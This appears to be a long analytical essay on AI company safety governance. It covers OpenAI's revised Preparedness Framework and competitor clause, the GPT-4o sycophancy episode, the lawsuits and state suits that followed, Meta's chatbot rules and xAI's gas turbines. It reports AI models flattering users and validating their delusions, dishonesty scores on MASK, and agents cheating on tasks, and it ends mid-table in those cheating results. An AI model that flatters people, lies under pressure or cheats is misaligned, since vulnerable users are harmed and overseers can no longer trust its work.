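Under the new version, OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a risk, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had already reached "medium" on it. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules and investigations of misuse would deal with it. Nuclear and radiological risks, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, became subjects for research without thresholds.

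OpenAI also removed the levels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no part in how the framework worked. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which let OpenAI release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Fortune (2025) presented the change as a move from never releasing anything above medium risk to releasing high-risk models with precautions. The practical change is smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied after safeguards and the new High label describes the model before them. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. The new version replaces the score that safeguards had to achieve with a requirement that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

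The 2023 version promised that qualified outsiders would audit OpenAI's test results. In the 2025 version, outside evaluation happens if OpenAI considers it warranted and it is available and feasible. The document's list of changes omits this one. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the new wording is weaker but more honest, because the company had ignored the original promise.

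*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework requires and what it only encourages or allows. The framework often uses the word "require", but its requirements bind the staff more than the chief executive, because he or someone he designates makes every final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

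### The competitor clause and its four conditions

The framework's "Marginal risk" section lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

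Suppose a rival releases a model without safeguards that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended networks, and OpenAI sells an equally capable model. OpenAI trains its model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, and restricts the advanced hacking functions to customers whose identity it has checked. OpenAI loses sales because of the identity checks and would like to drop them.

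OpenAI would need more evidence than the rival's advertising to confirm that the situation has changed. It could run its own hacking tests on R and then ask R for help with attacks to see whether it refuses. This is fairly easy if R is open to the public. The public acknowledgement is easier still, because the clause sets no deadline for it and does not require OpenAI to name the rival.

The condition on overall risk is the difficult one. Suppose criminals carried out 10 serious attacks a year with AI before R and 30 after it. OpenAI's identity checks used to prevent 20 attacks a year, but those attackers now use R, so the checks prevent only one, by somebody who wouldn't bother to learn another company's product. Dropping the checks would raise the total from 30 to 31. The extra attack is about 3% of the 30 attacks after R, but 10% of the 10 before it. The clause does not define "meaningfully".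 If five companies reasoned in the same way, they would add five attacks, although each would think it had made little difference.

Because R has no safeguards, OpenAI would remain more protective even if it kept only its refusals or only its monitoring. So it could meet all four conditions and drop the checks. If the rival added proper safeguards to R a month later, OpenAI's model would become the easier one to misuse, and many of the 20 attacks might return. The clause does not oblige OpenAI to restore its checks then.

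### Arguments for and against the clause

The example also shows why someone might want such a clause. Once R is available, a restriction that used to prevent 20 attacks prevents one, but it inconveniences legitimate customers, including people who defend networks, as much as before. If OpenAI kept the restriction and lost those customers to R, they would be using a product with no safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which otherwise criticizes the company harshly, supports the clause for a different reason. If a company can admit to lowering its safeguards without breaking its own policy, it has less reason to hide it. The critique expresses doubt that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rivals, but favors a public promise to do so over no promise.

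One objection to the clause is that companies could each cite another to justify weaker safeguards. The fourth condition gives some protection, since two companies cannot each be more protective than the other and so cannot take turns undercutting each other. But every company with such a clause could cite the same careless rival and lower its safeguards to just above that rival's level. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can often remove, are only months behind the best closed ones, so a company that wanted to use the clause could soon have grounds to do so.

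OpenAI also judges whether it has met its own conditions. It has to share information about its safeguards but needs no outside approval. A company losing customers to a rival is badly placed to decide whether matching that rival would be harmless.

Another part of the framework may matter more in practice than the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews models, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without OpenAI formally invoking the clause, so the four conditions, including the public acknowledgement, would not apply.

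### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. It would have had to announce doing so, and it made no announcement even when its models crossed the thresholds.

The first disputed case concerned the wording of the framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own commitments and therefore SB 53. They disagreed over whether High cyber capability alone requires safeguards against a misbehaving model, or only when the model can also work for long periods without direction. OpenAI took the second view. The text is unclear, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted the ambiguity ten months earlier.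 The ambiguity is still a poor defence, since OpenAI wrote the text, interpreted it in its own favour, and could have corrected it before releasing the model.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI added that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It now monitored far more of its internal work, and this monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

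OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model with its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's conduct only partly fits its framework. The framework called for the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, but some work on Astra continued throughout. OpenAI could reply that the controls it announced on 7 August were those safeguards, but nobody outside the company can check that because the framework had never defined a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it released Astra under the 2025 text. It promised a revision in August, yet the posts listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9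 November include no new version.

Still, OpenAI did slow down, even though a close competitor had given it an excuse not to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI did not cite a rival's actions as a reason for either the delay or the later release. But the delay was short and followed a security breach that had embarrassed the company, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a longer, more expensive one.

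### A second framework, written for regulators

On 28 May 2026, between those two cases, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, intended to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but the new document differs from it in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
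|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but without defined levels of risk |
| Competitor clause | Yes | No |
| Changes to the text | OpenAI's leadership decides, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes; the company publishes important ones, with reasons, within 30 days |

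The 2026 document thus brings back a version of the risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, though the company considers monitoring after release a better way to address manipulation than testing before release. The document's top two tiers for cybersecurity and biology repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

The new document's lack of a competitor clause could matter because OpenAI names that document as the framework SB 53 obliges it to follow. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, with no exception for what rivals have done. So if OpenAI used the clause in its older Preparedness Framework to weaken its safeguards, it would still have to show that the risk was acceptable under the new document. But OpenAI sets the acceptable level itself. A regulator may also find it harder to treat a breach of the Preparedness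 Framework as a breach of the law, because that framework is no longer the document OpenAI offers to California.

### Who decides after the conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return. Euronews (2026) compared the company's 2018 charter with the principles it issued in April 2026. The charter stated that OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity. It also committed OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. The 2026 principles put more of the work on society, which, Euronews reports, would need to contend with each new level of AI capability and integrate it.

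In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The conversion removed the limit on investors' returns and made raising money easier. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its funding depend on the conversion.

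The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have contested OpenAI's conversion, secured some safety protections in their agreements with the company. When directors decide safety questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A Safety and Security Committee on the Foundation's board can require extra safeguards or stop a release. The agreements give the committee firmer legal backing than a company policy would, because OpenAI cannot rewrite them on its own. The committee's independence is less certain, because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the conversion.

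The chief executive still makes the day-to-day decisions. He or his delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations but cannot block a decision, and he can act without consulting it. If OpenAI wanted to use the competitor clause, he would decide whether the four conditions were met, and his decision would stand unless the committee overruled it. OpenAI's posts about delaying and releasing Astra do not mention the committee, so its part in those decisions is unknown.

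In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This partly restores the independent checking that OpenAI promised in 2023 and dropped in 2025, although the chief executive still decides whether to release a model.

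## ChatGPT's growth and the protection of its users

Pressure to release a model first causes most of its harm before launch, by shortening testing. Pressure to gain and keep users lasts as long as the product is on sale, and it influences what kind of product the company wants to make. Longer testing would not relieve this pressure, because some of the tests measure which version users like best.

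Users may also prefer the less safe version. In the race model, b is the share of the cost of safety that a developer recovers through extra sales, and it is negative if safety drives buyers away. At b = −0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and e = 1 chooses a safety level of about 0.13, compared with 0.2 if buyers were indifferent. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when users in a trial preferred a version of ChatGPT that flattered them.

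### How approval teaches a model to flatter

A sycophantic model puts agreeing with its users and flattering them ahead of telling the truth. A company can produce one unintentionally. OpenAI trains a model first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like it.

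The weight given to each of these signals can change which answer the training favours. Suppose a user asks about putting his savings into a business that will probably fail. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, with 0.74 against 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.68, and the training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody has changed the definition of a good answer. Approval is also a poor guide because it comes too early. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button is recording how he felt on reading the answer, perhaps a year before the business fails.

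### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model since May 2024, and OpenAI updated its personality every few months. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

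*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then compared these in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. Staff called the winning version HH.

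| Check before release | Result for the April update | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill and behaviour | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Among the best of the candidates | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | Effects on the users themselves |
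| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | Nothing obliged the company to act on a feeling |

OpenAI put users' feedback ahead of expert testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, they worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because it is more forgivable to overrule a vague concern than a specific warning.

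The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. They soon complained of absurd praise. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first public explanation, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

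OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, but this did not solve the problem. The company went back to a version from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. It kept the March version because it did not want to lose that version's gains in science and coding, and a sycophantic model remained the default until August.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have caught the sycophancy because it covers only catastrophic harm, whether in lives or money.

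### What OpenAI was aiming for

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to count how often people used its chatbot. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial among colleagues who cared about impressive research rather than traffic. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

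In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four of them said that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and complained that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also aimed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The company missed that target, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT's weekly users later peaked at 910 million, according to Palazzolo and Drew's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*.

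There is good evidence that OpenAI had growth targets for ChatGPT, though the details come from unnamed employees. OpenAI doesn't deny that it watches return rates. Its spokesperson told the New York Times that returning users show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to", and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Return rates can reflect usefulness, but they also rise when a lonely person can't stop talking to a chatbot.

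### Protections, adult content and advertising

OpenAI made most of its decisions about protecting users after the April episode, and some of them pulled in opposite directions.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Made the less flattering GPT-5 the default and withdrew GPT-4o, then gave it back to paying customers within days when users complained |
| September 2025 | Introduced parental controls |
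| October 2025 | Announced erotic conversations for adults, planned for December but later postponed |
| January 2026 | Began to estimate users' ages, so as to give minors a more restricted version |
| February 2026 | Began to test advertisements in the United States, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | Introduced ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI introduced parental controls almost three years after it launched ChatGPT, and a month after the first lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The suit may well have sped up their release, but OpenAI's safety staff had been working on protections for vulnerable users since at least June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects that the controls work only if a family links the child's account to a parent's. It also alleges that the free version has no age verification. OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from behaviour,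 which does fall short of verification.

Altman justified the turn towards adult content by writing that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI had banned developers from using its technology for such content in 2021, after a dispute over Replika, an app whose users fell in love with its chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company then, said the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

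Advertising changes the company's incentives. A subscriber who chats for five hours a day uses more computing power than one who chats for five minutes, but pays the same fee. Free users who see advertisements bring in more money the longer they stay. When OpenAI announced the advertisements, it said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Nobody outside the company can check that without seeing how it chooses between versions of ChatGPT.

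### How many users show signs of crisis

After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of its users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap.

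These numbers are large because ChatGPT has so many users, and many of these people would have been in distress without it. Judging its effect would require the rate among similar people who don't use it, or among the same users under an earlier model. OpenAI can't easily supply the second rate, because in the spring of 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The sample also dates from after GPT-5's release, so it doesn't measure how users fared during the months when the sycophantic versions were the default.

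Some mental health professionals thought OpenAI was understating the risk. They told the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

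### The private lawsuits

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In court it denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

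Seven more suits followed in November, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* by Batt and Dinçer (2025), who both work for a group that represents plaintiffs. At least two concern a change in ChatGPT. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) says that Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, had used ChatGPT for emails and work for nearly two years when it changed "without warning" and persuaded him that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break the internet's encryption.

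In February 2026 a California court brought twelve such cases together before one judge, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product, because the families could then argue that its design was defective and might not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In an earlier case against Character Technologies, which makes role-playing chatbots, a federal court in Florida was willing to treat a chatbot as a product, but that ruling does not bind the judge in California. Courts have also not settled how far a chatbot's answers are protected by free-speech law or by the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

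Courts have decided narrower points so far, and neither of two rulings from April 2026 settles whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. A federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its suit despite OpenAI's argument that it was too similar to a case in state court, Courthouse News reports. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

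OpenAI has a different defence in a case where a user attacked other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

### The states sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman personally as a defendant. Its complaint alleges that the company deceptively advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable and created a public nuisance. It describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to keep people talking, because long conversations supply training data and sell subscriptions. Brooks, for instance, paid for a subscription after ChatGPT told him he needed one to develop his theory.

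Florida's evidence shows that ChatGPT often agreed with users. A former OpenAI researcher who read Brooks's chat logs found agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's messages and flattery in 91%. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations, but it examined only conversations that users had shared publicly, and "yes" is often the right answer. This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, because the company's own account, that it failed to look for the problem and then trusted the wrong measure, also explains it.

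On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The same outside lawyers helped to prepare them, so the suits are closer to one argument filed in eight courts than to independent investigations. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing.

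OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research has been cited as evidence that the company presented a false image. A state can argue under consumer-protection law that the pledge helped mislead customers, which gives an old voluntary promise some legal weight.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask for limits on the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That request is far removed from teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT, and the states would presumably find it much harder to win.

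*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) points out that all the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

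Politics plays some part. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although New York and California, both led by Democrats, lead a separate multistate investigation. Texas sued on 23 October. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Musk's support is a reason to wait for the evidence, though it doesn't make the allegations false.

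### From growth targets to harm

The evidence that OpenAI had growth targets is stronger than the evidence that those targets changed ChatGPT, and the evidence that the change hurt people is weaker still. Critics often treat these three claims as one.

User data changed the product. OpenAI says it released the April update because the people who tried it liked it, and four employees told the New York Times that a higher daily return rate was part of HH's appeal. This doesn't show that a target drove the decision. The 5% goal dates from October, six months after the update, so it can't have prompted that release. The goal may help explain why OpenAI then let customers choose a "friendly" personality and planned to allow erotic conversations, but many users had also asked for the old warmth back. Internal documents could settle the question, and New York has subpoenaed OpenAI's records on engagement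 and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

Harm is harder to trace to a particular change. The widely criticized April version was in use for less than a week. Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before its release, so his parents' case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. Chat logs also can't establish what a person would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

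The best evidence that design matters is an October 2025 comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University. They found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. So OpenAI was able to build a model that handled these conversations better, but the comparison does not show how many people it would have saved.

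OpenAI also had a warning about heavy use from its own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers did not decide how much each person used it, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. The results came out in March 2025, but a month later OpenAI was counting users' daily return in HH's favour.

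The courts may never decide how the three claims are connected. The families have to prove that ChatGPT caused harm, but not why OpenAI designed it as it did, because a design can be defective whatever the motive. The states mainly have to prove that OpenAI misled its customers, which it could have done without a growth target.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, in the words of the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Forty-four attorneys general then sent a warning to Meta and eleven other AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.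 OpenAI can plausibly say that ChatGPT's flattery was an unintended result of training and that its tests missed it. Meta has no such excuse, because its staff had considered how a chatbot should talk to a child and approved the wrong answer. A wish to keep young users talking is an obvious explanation, but the rules don't give the staff's reasons, so it remains an inference, as it does for OpenAI.

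## xAI's fast build-out and the opposition to its data centres

The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern people who used its chatbot. Elon Musk's xAI has also angered people who live near the gas turbines that power its chatbot, Grok, and who may never have used it. Switching to another product wouldn't protect them, so they depend on the law.

### Two data centres in a hurry

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, when OpenAI was already more than seven years old. The same month, he signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months.

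xAI tried to catch up by building faster than anyone else. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to investors, the first part of the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, came online in 122 days. The first part of Colossus II took 91 days. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison flatters xAI somewhat, because the two years are for building on undeveloped land and Colossus went into an existing factory.

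xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers to get electricity that quickly. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the turbines in April 2026. The table combines dates from the NAACP's complaint with later turbine counts from Gizmodo's *xAI got sued over its gas turbines* and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

| Date | What xAI and its subsidiaries did |
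|---|---|
| March 2024 | Leased the first Memphis site |
| August 2024 | Had 16 turbines there (105 megawatts) |
| March 2025 | Had 35 turbines there (421 megawatts) and acquired the Colossus II site |
| July 2025 | Bought land for a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from Colossus II |
| August 2025 | Brought the first three turbines to Southaven |
| December 2025 | Had 27 turbines in Southaven (495 megawatts) |
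| May 2026 | Had 46 there |
| June 2026 | Had 57 there |

xAI had no air permits when it started the turbines at either site. It later obtained one for a different set of turbines in Memphis. According to the complaint, an xAI vice president told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at the first data centre.

### The case for speed

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, argues that whoever can add computing power fastest will lead in AI. More compute lets a company train models more often and give them longer to work on each problem. Better and cheaper models then attract more users. Electricity is scarce, and SpaceX points out that American generation grew by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast. A company that waits for the grid to supply its power could fall behind rivals at home and abroad.

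Musk has backed pacing (deliberately slowing AI so that safety work can keep up), but he also has a safety argument for competing. He has argued since 2023 that an AI built to understand the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. If he is right, it matters that a developer with this aim takes the lead.

Officials have also made arguments in the Southaven case. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* describes a statement that discussed the military's use of AI in the campaign against Iran and warned that cutting the data centre's power would make it harder to keep pace with adversaries. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court about xAI's $20 billion investment in his state.

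These are serious reasons to want the data centres, but they do less to justify running turbines without the usual pollution controls. Installing those controls would have taken xAI some time and money but would not have stopped it from building.

### Do turbines on trailers need a permit?

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The permit obliges the owner to use the best available pollution controls. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt. The regulator considered them mobile, because each would remain on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than twelve months.

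The NAACP answers that federal rules treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even when it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". Mississippi's rules list fifteen exemptions, and none covers equipment that is on site only briefly. Even on the regulator's reading, the exemption for the first three turbines expired on 1 August 2026, unless xAI had removed them by then.

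The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. In October its lawyers put the nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons, in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). These figures are all calculations of what the plant could emit. Gizmodo reported that nobody was monitoring actual emissions because the state classed the turbines as temporary. xAI fitted 14 of the first 27 with catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, but the other 13 had only water injection.

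An xAI subsidiary has since obtained a permit for 41 different turbines on the same land. The permit allows them to emit 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and they can generate 1,200 megawatts, so the limit is about 0.35 tons per megawatt. If the NAACP's estimate is right, the figure for the 27 unpermitted turbines is 3.4 tons per megawatt, almost ten times as much. The subsidiary applied after work began in August 2025 and had the permit by mid-April 2026, so waiting for it would have delayed the power plant by perhaps eight months, plus construction time. That is a long delay in an industry where free models trail the best ones by about four months.

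The nearest homes are within a mile of the turbines, and nine schools are within three miles. Monitors in the area already record more ozone than the federal standard allows. About 39% of residents in Southaven and more than half in neighbouring Horn Lake are Black. The first Memphis site is beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. One NAACP member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the Southaven plant, wears earplugs at night. Other residents have brought a proposed class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

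### The government takes xAI's side

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. xAI argued that this is unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce the law. The Justice Department joined the case and claimed a right to end such suits whenever it chooses. On 19 October 2026 the federal court in Mississippi found no plausible reading of the Act that gives the government this power. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP itself (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The administration's own Environmental Protection Agency, however, had ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits before they run (Earthjustice, *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*).

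On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she found the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that it did not bind the court. xAI can therefore say that it asked the regulator and followed the answer. This makes it look less like xAI knowingly broke the law, though it had also run turbines without permits in Memphis a year earlier.

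The ruling lets the case continue and imposes no penalty. The maximum penalty for each violation is $124,426 a day, or about $45 million a year. SpaceX's AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so an order to switch off the turbines would worry the company more than a fine. The NAACP asked for such an order on 6 May, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

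### A safety framework with a generous pass mark

xAI was much slower with its safety documents than with its buildings. The draft framework that it released in February 2025, when its Seoul promise called for a final one, applied only to unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took until August.

The August framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and sets a numerical limit for each. Before deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests, such as those for help with dangerous weapons. Its rate of lying must also be below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true.

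xAI's numeric limits are easier for a reader to check than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. But the second limit is very lenient for a company that advertises a truth-seeking AI, and MASK is a poor test for loss of control, because a model could be honest in conversation and still resist being shut down. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for a version of Grok 4.1 that it released in November 2025, and both passed.

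xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. The day before, xAI had disabled some of Grok's functions on Musk's social network X after the chatbot praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the missing card, and one of them, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, called the release "reckless". They worked for competitors whose own records were imperfect, as Marks conceded. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The card appeared on 20 August, 42 days after the model, compared with 22 days for Google's first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI did better with Grok 4.1, whose card came out with the model.

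In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat on tasks, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
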